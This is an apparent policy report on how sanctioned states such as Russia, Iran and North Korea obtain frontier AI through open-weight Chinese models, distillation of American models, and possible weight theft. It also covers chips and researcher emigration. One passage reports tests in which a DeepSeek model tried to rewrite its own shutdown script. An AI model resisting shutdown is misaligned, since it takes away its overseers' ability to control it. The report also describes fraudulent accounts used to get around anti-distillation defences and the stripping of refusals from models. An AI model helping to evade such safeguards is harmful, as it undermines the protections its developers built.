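Chinese models also have political biases. DeepSeek's, for example, follow the Communist Party's line on sensitive subjects, as The Russia Program points out. This matters little for writing code, and Russia may not mind the party's line on Taiwan, but its line on Central Asia or the history of the Russian-Chinese border could be more awkward. Further training can remove much of this bias. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

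A downloaded model also comes without the filters its maker runs on its own servers. This helps hacking groups, since nothing outside the model blocks their requests, but the filters also protect users. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in tests by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down in 40% of runs without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them. An army that runs such a model has to build its own safeguards or accept the risk.

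### Will China keep publishing?

Russia, Iran and North Korea cannot control whether developers release new open-weight models. They can keep using the weights they already have, which nobody can switch off. But if strong new models stopped appearing, a state with an access lag of five months today would be 17 months behind in a year, unless it trained better models itself.

In July, Chinese officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). In a speech later that month, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to stay secure and controllable. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two.

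On 16 October two Chinese ministries published draft export controls that cover 23 AI technologies, and they took public comments until 15 November. The draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on the state's key sensitive data, and from AI agents that serve defence or central government, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Ordinary open releases would get a licence automatically. The developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for open releases by 22 October, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

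Beijing isn't stopping open releases, but it is building the means to do so, as The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) also argues. Even if licences are automatic at first, a ministry could later make them harder to get. The draft export controls aren't aimed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). They could hardly single out Iran anyway, because anyone can copy a model's weights once a company publishes them.

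On 3 December, DeepSeek published a policy that keeps its commitment to open weights but requires a separate approval before it releases them. Under the policy, the company compares each new model with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

- **Weaker than the best open model:** DeepSeek can publish the weights under its standard procedure.
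- **As good as the best open model or better, but below the leading closed ones:** DeepSeek must reduce the risks, test the model without its filters and get approval from its ethics committee.
- **Level with the leading closed models in any area:** DeepSeek may publish only if its analysis shows a clear safety margin.

These standards are relative, so they change as other developers release stronger models. When Moonshot published K3, it raised the threshold above which a DeepSeek model needs special approval. A model four or five months behind the closed frontier would usually fall into the middle group, and DeepSeek could still release it. The strictest rule applies only when DeepSeek catches up. But the policy compares DeepSeek's models only with closed models that the public can use online. If American companies keep their strongest models private, DeepSeek's models will reach the top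 group sooner, and DeepSeek may withhold more of them.

The policy relies on expert judgment with no fixed limits, and it binds only DeepSeek. Chinese companies seem unlikely to stop releasing open models entirely in the next year. They are more likely to delay or withhold some of their best models, or at least the versions that are good at hacking.

Sanctioned states could still have some access to the models without the weights. The October draft exempts models that foreigners use over the internet, so a Russian company could still pay for an online service in China, though a defence ministry would be reluctant to send its secrets to a Chinese server. Russia might also be able to negotiate a private copy, but Iran and North Korea have less to offer in return.

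### Should America offer open models of its own?

The Russia Program thinks Washington should respond to Russia's dependence on Chinese models by encouraging American companies to publish strong open models for civilian use. It argues that Russian developers worry less about the price or quality of Western tools than about suddenly losing access to them. Microsoft, Oracle and SAP suspended deliveries and support within months of the 2022 invasion. Nobody can switch off a downloaded model, so Russians might trust an American one, and their software would then follow American technical standards.

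The argument is similar for the rest of the world. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) expect the spread of Chinese open models to change which countries depend on whom for technology. This gives American companies a good reason to publish open models, but Russians could download those too.

The proposal has a weak point as a policy towards Russia. The Russia Program says Washington had leverage in 2022 because it could disconnect Russia from American software. Washington would give up that power by releasing open models. It would keep only its influence through habits and standards, which is much harder to measure and has not stopped Russia from building weapons with American parts.

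The other objection is that an army can use an open model as easily as a bank can. The Russia Program wants to treat civilian language models more leniently than chips for targeting systems, but the same model can draft a loan agreement or help plan a strike, and its publisher can't see how it is used. Licence terms do little to prevent military use. Meta's terms for its Llama models forbade it, yet in 2024 researchers linked to the Chinese army described a military chatbot they had built on one. Whisper, which was on the Kimsuky server, is also an American model.

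Russia's army can already download Chinese models, so an American open model of the same quality would add little. But it would also give Russian developers little reason to switch. To win many of them over, an American model would have to be clearly better than the Chinese ones, which would also make it the best model the Russian army could get.

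## Copying closed models: distillation and stolen weights

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the weights of their strongest models, but customers can send the models requests over the internet and get answers back. A rival can still gain from such a model by training another one on its answers, which is called distillation, or by stealing its weights. American companies and agencies accuse Chinese laboratories of distilling American models on an enormous scale. There is no publicly known theft of a frontier model's weights.

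### How one model learns from another

Distillation trains a weaker "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". The developer collects the teacher's answers to many prompts, discards the bad answers (such as code that fails its tests) and trains the student to produce the rest. AI companies routinely do this with their own large models to make smaller, cheaper ones, as Anthropic points out in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

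A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. A developer that distills its own model can see all these probabilities. It adjusts the student to make this quantity as small as possible at each step:

loss = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

Here p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A customer usually sees only the token that the teacher chose, so the formula reduces to −log q(x) for that token. The student learns that the teacher wrote "therefore", but not that "however" was almost as likely. An outsider needs more answers to make up for the missing probabilities.

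The most useful answers for distillation include the teacher's reasoning. Current models work through hard problems in text before they reply, and a student trained on that text can learn the method as well as the result. American companies therefore hide or summarise the reasoning, and distillers try to recover it. A teacher can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. Anthropic says this is one of the ways DeepSeek used Claude.

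In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested how much models gain from imitating a closed one. They trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, but the models had mainly picked up ChatGPT's style and barely improved on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving.

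DeepSeek got much further in January 2025 by training a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 800,000 examples from its own reasoning model, R1. The trained model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1 and 47% for the same Qwen model after reinforcement learning without a teacher. DeepSeek added that surpassing a teacher model might still take a stronger starting model and more reinforcement learning.

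A small student model also can't store all the facts that a large teacher does, and distillation doesn't reveal the data or training methods used to build the teacher. Safeguards tend to be lost too, because the company's filters stay on its servers and the student may never be trained on examples of the teacher refusing requests.

### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September it had reported much higher numbers and accused more laboratories. The counts in the table come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). They cover different periods, so the last column gives a daily average.

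| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic also named SenseTime, which bought other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax, which allegedly set up a shell company to resell access to American models and keep the transcripts.

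Not all of these exchanges were training data. Alibaba also used Claude to develop its training software, and Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and showed the customers Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them.

Anthropic's count of Alibaba's exchanges rose quickly. In June Anthropic told American lawmakers that it had counted 28.8 million exchanges, or 640,000 a day, from more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026). If the total for May to July is right, at least 122 million exchanges came in the eight weeks after 5 June, or more than 2 million a day. Either Alibaba more than tripled its activity or Anthropic got better at spotting its accounts.

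OpenAI's case is much smaller. It noticed suspicious activity on 1 July, saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and shut the operation down on 28 July, by which time it had found 15,000 users. OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the activity but published no evidence, according to Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). In February it had warned Congress that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around its defences, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. Anthropic has explained more of its reasoning, for example that it matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers.

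On 8 September the American government backed the companies. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI, named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). It also described distillation as a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The laboratories have said much less. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment in June from the state newspaper Global Times, which instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute. Tian accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away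 the ladder", according to Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). Anthropic accused SenseTime itself less than three months later.

In 2025, when the journal *Nature* published DeepSeek's R1 paper, the company denied deliberately training on OpenAI's output but acknowledged that its web data included text written by other companies' models.

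Neither the ministry nor Tian addresses the fake accounts. It is fair to say that distillation in general is a neutral technique, but that doesn't explain why a company would need thousands of false identities to use it.

### What the companies have done since

Anthropic gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning and keeps the full version encrypted. For its newest models, it also checks that customers return the encrypted record unaltered and in its original conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the check applies to all accounts using Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On the cheaper Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 models, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, so older accounts are exempt. Anthropic has also trained programs to recognise distillation, and can require proof of identity from accounts that seem to be in unsupported countries such as China,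 Russia and Iran. OpenAI fixed the flaw behind the July campaign and tightened its sign-up checks.

Anthropic said in October that early results showed distillers were getting 90 to 99% less data, EconoTimes reported. The company can only measure the distillation it detects, so the real reduction could be smaller. The protection also required some legitimate developers to rewrite their software, and the filters can block harmless requests, though in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

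Martindale notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) that it is harder to stop a laboratory from buying transcripts of other people's conversations with a model than to block its own requests. American companies don't sell to users in China, so a grey market supplies Chinese students, programmers and professors with access, often at 70 to 90% below the official price. Resellers keep prices low partly by selling their customers' conversations to AI developers. Uren doubts that Washington can break up this market, since ordinary customers pay for it and distillation is a by-product. The administration also shelved a plan to put DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies on a trade blacklist, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing.

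### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

The three American agencies call distillation the core of the six companies' AI strategy, "not merely a supplement", based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. These are good evidence that the laboratories valued the data, but they don't measure how much it improved their models.

Some of the advisory's dates are also inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But R1 came out in January 2025, and the listed models include GPT-5, from August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates would still be wrong because GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025. The advisory is probably more reliable about who ran campaigns than about which data went into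 which model.

The same agencies say Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. American export controls blocked access to Fable for part of that time. Pretraining a model with 2.8 trillion parameters almost certainly takes longer than the 37 days between the two dates, so Fable's answers can only have shaped the last stage of training. The activity OpenAI saw peaked after K3's announcement and could only have helped later models.

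Distilled datasets are also much smaller than pretraining datasets. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, they would total about 300 billion tokens. Alibaba pretrained Qwen 2.5 on up to 18 trillion, 60 times as many. But 300 billion tokens is a lot for later training. DeepSeek needed only 800,000 examples to bring its small student model close to R1 in mathematics. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

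The hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is harder to interpret. Anthropic warned that it rivalled that of Claude Mythos, which is not available to the general public, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). But Anthropic has seen no attempt to distill the Mythos models. Z.ai had tried to distill Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and turned to another American company's leading model, using Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. So if Anthropic's comparison is right, either distilling weaker public models was enough to produce this ability or much of it came from Z.ai's own work.

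Distillation probably saves Chinese laboratories months of work in coding, reasoning and running agents, but it doesn't explain how they build and pretrain the large models that learn from the data. According to ASIS International, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in April that distilled products could seem comparable on selected benchmarks, which implies that they may be weaker elsewhere. The new defences should provide a better test. If they cut the data by more than 90% and the next Chinese models still arrive four or five months behind, distillation was less important than the agencies think.

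### Could Russia, Iran or North Korea do the same?

Sanctioned states get much of the benefit of distillation even when they don't distill models themselves. If Moonshot trains a model on Claude's answers and publishes the weights, anyone in Moscow or Tehran can download the model.

A campaign of their own would not be very expensive. At the $25 per million tokens that Anthropic charged for Claude Opus's output, 300 billion tokens cost about $7.5 million, and perhaps $1 million to $2 million at grey-market prices. Training K3 on that text once would take roughly

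6 × (1.04 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP

since about 104 billion of its parameters work on each token. Yandex's Chervonenkis cluster could do that in 12 or 13 days.

Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale needs advanced chips and that export controls therefore limit it. The arithmetic suggests that this limit is weak when the student starts as a downloaded model and only learns from text. The limit is much stronger for reinforcement learning, because the student must generate huge numbers of its own attempts.

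There is no public evidence that any of the three countries has run such a campaign. The publicly known cases involve direct use of American models for tasks other than training a North Korean model. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft closed accounts linked to Kimsuky, the North Korean hacking group that later installed AI software on its own server. The hackers had used ChatGPT to find defence experts, write simple scripts and draft text that could be used in phishing emails. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes fraudulent job applications that resembled the known schemes of North Korean IT workers, though OpenAI couldn't establish where the users were.

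According to Anthropic, a hacking group whose methods and targets match those of Russian state espionage used Claude to automate much of its work against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Someone working with data from an agency linked to Russia's Ministry of Defence used Claude by accident, because DeepSeek passed that person's requests on to it. The requests contained working passwords for a Russian government database. The risk of such exposure gives a sanctioned government a good reason to run a downloaded model on its own machines.

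### RAND's five security levels

A thief who has the weights doesn't need fake accounts to use the model, and the owner can't cut off access. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, identified 38 ways to attack a laboratory and defined five levels of security, each of which should probably stop attackers up to a certain strength.

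| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
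| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's researchers judged that level 5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. For level 3 and above, they recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and watching for insider threats.

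Russia's intelligence services surely belong at level 4 and could probably reach level 5 for a high-priority target. North Korea and Iran are harder to place. The Bybit theft suggests North Korea has at least level 4 resources, and its IT workers who use false names could give it insider access.

The headcounts in RAND's table may already be too high, because ten people with good AI tools may now manage what took 100 in 2024. Anthropic's investigators think AI has largely closed the gap in labour and tools between state agencies and lone hackers. In one of their cases, criminals used a single stolen password-like token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Defenders have the same tools, but an attacker needs to find only one weakness among all the systems they protect.

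No leading laboratory has publicly claimed to meet RAND's security level 5. Since May 2025 Anthropic has applied a standard called ASL-3 to its strongest models. It is intended to stop most criminals and insiders, and explicitly excludes states that target the company with novel attacks or recruited staff. Among other measures, it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. At one megabyte a second, a 1.5-terabyte model would take about 17 days to leak, which gives security staff more time to notice. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgement on level 5 as an example of protection that one company can't achieve alone. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels and recommends higher ones as models become more dangerous.

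### Known thefts

Thieves have taken chip designs and trade secrets. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied thousands of pages about Google's TPU chips and the systems that link them into supercomputers, while planning a start-up in China. In July 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a Russian engineer to three years in prison for passing files from the chip companies ASML and NXP to a contact in Russia. Such files help countries with the engineers and factories to use them, so Russia, which has no advanced chip factory, would gain much less from them than China would.

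Some model weights have also been stolen or leaked. In 2022 hackers stole the image models of the small company NovelAI. Meta's first Llama model spread online in March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving it to approved researchers. In early 2024 a customer's employee leaked a test version of a model from the French company Mistral. None of these was the best model of its kind at the time.

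The closest publicly known attempt on a frontier laboratory happened in early 2023, when a hacker read OpenAI staff discussions on an internal forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models, the *New York Times* reported in July 2024.

The lack of a known case doesn't prove that no theft has occurred. An intelligence service would keep its success quiet, and the victim might not notice the theft or be required to report it. California's frontier AI law, for example, requires companies to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury.

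### What a thief would gain

Stealing the newest model would immediately cut a state's access lag to zero. If the company had not yet released the model, the state would be ahead of the public frontier.

The thief would first have to get the model running. If the company tuned it for Google's TPUs or Amazon's chips, which a sanctioned state doesn't have, engineers would need to adapt the software to Nvidia hardware. That is difficult but far easier than training a model. The number of copies the thief could run would then depend on its chips, as with a downloaded model. The table assumes the stolen model is as large as K3, though closed models may be larger or smaller.

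| | 10,000 H100e | 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Copies, using every chip | 180 | 18,000 |
| Agents at work | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Training in 100 days on 30% of the chips | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 9 × 10^26 FLOP |

The smaller figure is close to the estimate for Russia, and the larger one is close to what Chinese companies had openly bought by the end of 2025.

Both states could use the stolen model for espionage and hacking, and could retrain it to remove its refusals. They could also distill it much more effectively than any customer, because they would see all of its output probabilities and reasoning. At 30 tokens a second per agent, the smaller state could generate 300 billion tokens, the estimated total for Alibaba's campaign, in about 12 days. With older chips, this might take a month or two.

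The larger state is better placed to keep up once newer models overtake the stolen one. Stolen weights give a state the model's structure but not the data, training programs or failed experiments behind it. The smaller state can train the stolen model a little further, but its 9 × 10^24 FLOP is less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The larger state could use more than the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. With a million agents also helping its researchers, it might develop its own successor to the stolen model.

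For a state like Russia, the advantage from a stolen model lasts for a fairly predictable time, until anyone can download an open-weight model that is as good. If the best open-weight models stay five months behind the public frontier, a stolen copy of the best public model is useful for five months. A stolen model that is six months ahead of the public frontier would be useful for about eleven. Either would stay useful for much longer if Chinese companies stopped publishing their models' weights.

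Stolen weights are most useful to hackers in the first weeks after the theft, because a model that finds software flaws nobody else can find loses much of its value once defenders have an equally good one. To keep the advantage, the state would have to steal new weights every few months, perhaps from a company that had discovered the first intrusion and changed its defences.

A state with few chips might gain more by selling stolen weights than by running them. A buyer with the equivalent of a million H100s could run about 100 times as many agents as the state could, and could use them to build its next model. North Korea, which already steals to raise money, would have an obvious reason to offer the weights to a Chinese company for cash or chips. The company would risk American sanctions if anyone found out, and it might doubt that the stolen copy was complete, but it could test the model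 before paying.

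## Researchers and engineers

A state that has downloaded or stolen a strong model still needs skilled people to adapt it, and more of them to build the next one. Russia has enough capable people to build good models but too few chips to make full use of their skills. Iran educates many engineers, but many of the best leave the country. North Korea has a small skilled group, some of whom work as hackers or earn foreign currency by working under false names.

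### What China's laboratories show

Johnston and Zegart (2026) of the Hoover Institution, a Stanford think tank, counted 356 authors on DeepSeek's seven main papers up to V4 in April 2026, 31 of whom appear on all seven. Author lists leave out some support staff, and other Chinese developers have larger teams. But a few hundred good researchers can evidently build models close to the frontier if they have enough chips.

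China no longer depends on foreign universities to train its researchers and engineers. Of the 271 authors whose careers Johnston and Zegart could trace, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China.

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, found what looks like the opposite. They followed 100 Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and 10 had gone to China. The results differ mainly because DeepSeek's authors naturally include many returnees, while Sheehan and Zhuang started with people who already had American posts.

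One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is now among the strongest models that Russia, Iran and North Korea can download, so a few returnees can make a big difference.

More Chinese researchers also seem to be staying at home rather than going abroad. Chinese institutions employed 11% of the top researchers at NeurIPS in 2019 and 28% in 2022, while the share at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%. In 2025, authors based in China led 40% of the articles published by the Association for Computing Machinery, double their share in 2020, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). The United States still has the most AI researchers, but the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

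### Russia's losses

Russia inherited a strong system of mathematical education from the Soviet Union. Moscow State University won the ICPC, the world's main university programming contest, in 2018 and 2019. A commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu calls Russia a youth academy for foreign AI laboratories but does not give the number of people they have hired. It mentions Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, but he left Russia as a small child, so his career is weak evidence about Russian universities.

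Russia's research workforce was shrinking long before 2022. It fell from 992,000 researchers in 1990 to 348,000 in 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Exodus of Russian Researchers Grew Fivefold Since 2012* (2021). The Academy of Sciences said then that almost 70,000 scientists and highly qualified specialists were leaving each year. Most of them can't have been researchers, since 70,000 is a fifth of the 2019 total.

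Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Haemorrhaging brains* (2024) used ORCID, a register where researchers list their own jobs, to find that at least 2,500 left Russia between the invasion of Ukraine and late 2023. About 1,600 had moved to foreign institutions, and the other 900 had dropped their Russian affiliation or added a new country, according to The Moscow Times' *At Least 2.5K Scholars Left Russia Since Ukraine Invasion* (2024).

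The same article said that 30% of registered scholars had left Russia in 2022, but that figure appears to be the share of job-changers who went abroad, up from 10% in earlier years. Meduza's *At least 2,500 scholars have left Russia since start of full-scale invasion* (2024) reports that more than 130,000 people on ORCID have listed a Russian institution, so the 2,500 counted as having left are about 2% of them. The true number is probably higher, because many people update their records late or never.

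A study by Moscow's Higher School of Economics, described in Goble (2025), estimates that Russia loses about 0.8% of its roughly 350,000 researchers a year, or about 2,800 people. That is slower than in 2022 but comparable to the rate when the Soviet Union collapsed. The president of the Academy of Sciences says that many are coming back, but the study found no such reversal.

Estimates for programmers vary more:

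- An industry association said in March 2022 that 50,000 to 70,000 IT workers had already left, Fortune (2022) reported.
- Digital minister Maksut Shadayev later put the number at 100,000, or 10% of the total, and said that 80% of them still worked for the Russian market. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Code running out* (2023) reported this alongside open data suggesting that as many as one in four developers had gone.
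- Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, which has no reason to play down the losses, counts only a little over 20,000 in three years, according to Ukrinform's *Russian IT industry is in systemic crisis, losing personnel*.

If Shadayev is right, Russian employers lost the work of about 20,000 people, or 2% of the workforce. Few of the emigrants seem to be returning. The Bell's *Are Russia's war emigrants heading home?* cites research finding that no more than 8% of all wartime emigrants have returned since summer 2023.

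These totals don't show how much Russian AI has suffered, because building a strong model takes a few hundred specialists and no one has counted them separately. At least eight AI companies that started in Russia have moved abroad, according to *The Kremlin*, published by the Indian think tank Gateway House.

### Too few chips for the people who stayed

Sber and Yandex kept enough people to build their own language models, image generators and assistants. Neither model team has a reliable public headcount, but both still produce new versions regularly. Sber also has a research institute, AIRI. The Yandex browser, which includes the Alice assistant, has about 71 million monthly users, according to Huxiu.

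Their managers mostly blame a lack of computing power for the gap with China. Sber's Herman Gref told the bank's technology conference in September that the winners are those who can run many experiments in parallel, the radio station Govorit Moskva reported. Yandex's director of AI development also blamed unequal access to computing power that month, according to Business FM. Both companies have an interest in blaming the shortage because they want more chips, but the arithmetic supports their explanation.

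DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. The 8,000 H100s that Russia got through India could complete that run in about 15 days if they were all in one cluster. But DeepSeek's figure leaves out the earlier experiments that showed its engineers what to build. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research computing for experiments, not final runs.

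If each researcher developing language models needs eight servers, or 64 chips, for experiments, 10,000 chips would support only about 150 researchers, even if none were used to serve customers. Russia surely has more than 150 people who could do this work. Ukrainian drones also hit data centres run by Sber and Yandex in October, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

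Some Russian developers think better methods can make up for the missing chips. In bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025), Stanislav Yezhov of the software company Astra Group called this focus on algorithms a possible competitive strength. China has roughly 280 times Russia's computing capacity. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given model by two-thirds each year, Russian engineers would need methods about five years ahead of China's to close that gap. This overstates the gap a little, since no single Chinese company has all of China's chips. But even a tenfold gap equals about two years of progress, and a lead that long is hard to keep when researchers publish and change jobs.

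Skill helps Russians more when they adapt other developers' models, as T-Bank did with Alibaba's. Tigran Khudaverdyan, a Yandex board member, said in September that Russia had the skills to build its own AI but could fall "catastrophically" behind if it gave up open models, according to The Moscow Times' Russian service. bne IntelliNews notes that some large Russian companies lack the expertise even to adapt models.

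### Iran's graduates

Iran's universities produce many papers and engineers. Vice President Hossein Afshin said in 2025 that the country had risen from 33rd to 30th in the Nature Index, Iran Daily reported. The index covers research in the natural and health sciences, so it is a poor measure of AI. Afshin also said Iran ranked between 14th and 17th in its region, near Turkey and Saudi Arabia. He probably meant a world ranking, since both are among the region's leaders.

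Many of Iran's best graduates leave. Maryam Mirzakhani, the first woman to win the Fields Medal in mathematics, studied at Sharif University of Technology before going to Harvard. In the early 2010s, about nine in ten Iranians with American science and engineering doctorates were still in the United States five years after graduating. The American travel ban of June 2025 barred most new Iranian students from the United States, so some engineers may stay in Iran or go to Europe or Canada instead.

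Afshin hopes that better training at home will persuade people to stay, and has announced free AI courses for about 2 million students. Iran's AI plan calls for 600,000 experts by the year that begins in March 2031, according to Recorded Future's *Iran's AI Ambitions* (2025). Most would use AI rather than build it, and 1,000 chips would keep only about 15 model developers busy.

Iran budgeted roughly $100 million for AI in the year to March 2025, compared with about $1.2 billion in the United Arab Emirates and $2 billion in Saudi Arabia. The whole Iranian budget would buy about 2,000 H100s at $50,000 each, the price smugglers have charged in China. Bureaucracy also slows the work. A council that answers to the supreme leader reviewed 18,000 documents for signs of Western influence before approving a new national AI organisation in 2024. Within a year, an Iranian news agency reported that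 the government might dissolve the organisation.

The 2026 war worsened conditions for technology firms and universities. During the 88-day internet blackout, many engineers would have struggled to download models, update software or serve customers abroad. The blackout and the strike on Sharif give young engineers more reason to leave.

### North Korea's small research community

North Korea opened an AI research institute in 2013 and an advanced technology centre at Kim Il Sung University in 2014. Many other universities have started AI programmes since 2018, according to Hyuk Kim in 38 North's *North Korea’s Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024). Kim Chaek University of Technology in Pyongyang won a silver medal at the 2019 International Collegiate Programming Contest, so the country has some excellent programmers.

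In a second study, 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), Kim searched an international database for papers containing any of about 800 technical terms. The search found 161 North Korean papers from 2017 to 2023, out of more than 2.5 million worldwide. That put the country 145th of 160, close to Togo. Some of the terms describe general statistical methods, so not all the papers are about AI. But the database leaves out North Korea's own journals, so the real output is probably higher.

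About 70 of the papers had Chinese co-authors. The North Koreans published with 45 universities and institutes in at least 12 countries, including the United States and South Korea, even though the UN had banned most scientific cooperation in November 2016. These collaborations did not necessarily all breach the ban. Some joint papers had little to do with AI, and one 2017 paper on controlling electric motors came from a project whose funding began before the ban. But one of that paper's North Korean authors had earned a doctorate at a Chinese university, and that kind of training is much harder to trace than a shipment of chips.

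Some of the research has obvious military uses. In a 2022 paper, North Korean scientists used reinforcement learning to train a program for a battle simulation, rewarding it for winning, for hitting the enemy with a larger share of its artillery shells and for surviving longer. Simulations like this can run on modest hardware.

Kim Il Sung University also sends students and researchers to Russia, the university's AI director said in The Moscow Times' *North Korea Seeks AI Collaboration With Russia* (2025). They can learn a lot there, but Russia has few chips to share. North Korea already has enough specialists and chips to hack with downloaded models, but it would need more specialists and thousands of times more chips to train a frontier model.

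### Are weak institutions the real cause?

The economist Aleksei Kiselev thinks the main problem in Russia and Iran is neither chips nor people. He argues in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (2026) that entrepreneurs won't build ambitious companies if powerful people can take them. In 2016 the historian Loren Graham told a Russian forum that the country wanted "the milk without the cow", meaning technology without secure property, independent courts or political competition.

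Kiselev says that sanctions helped Iranian start-ups in the 2010s, because they had little foreign competition, until members of the elite seized the successful ones and many founders gave up. Kiselev names no companies. Another reason for the decline, according to Recorded Future, is that investment in Iranian start-ups fell sharply after American sanctions returned in 2018. In Russia, Oleg Tinkov criticised the invasion in 2022 and claims that Kremlin pressure then forced the sale of a 35% stake in the bank that became T-Bank.

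Nebius is the best example of what Russian engineers can do outside Russia. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, built it from the businesses that Yandex's Dutch parent company kept when it sold the Russian ones. In 2025 Microsoft agreed to buy computing power from Nebius for about $17.4 billion over roughly five years, or about $3.5 billion a year. That is more than four times what all Russian customers spent on AI cloud services in 2025. Kiselev argues that no global company would trust a firm in Russia with its data, because the state could demand access. But Nebius can also buy Nvidia chips legally, so we can't tell from its success whether better institutions or better hardware mattered more.

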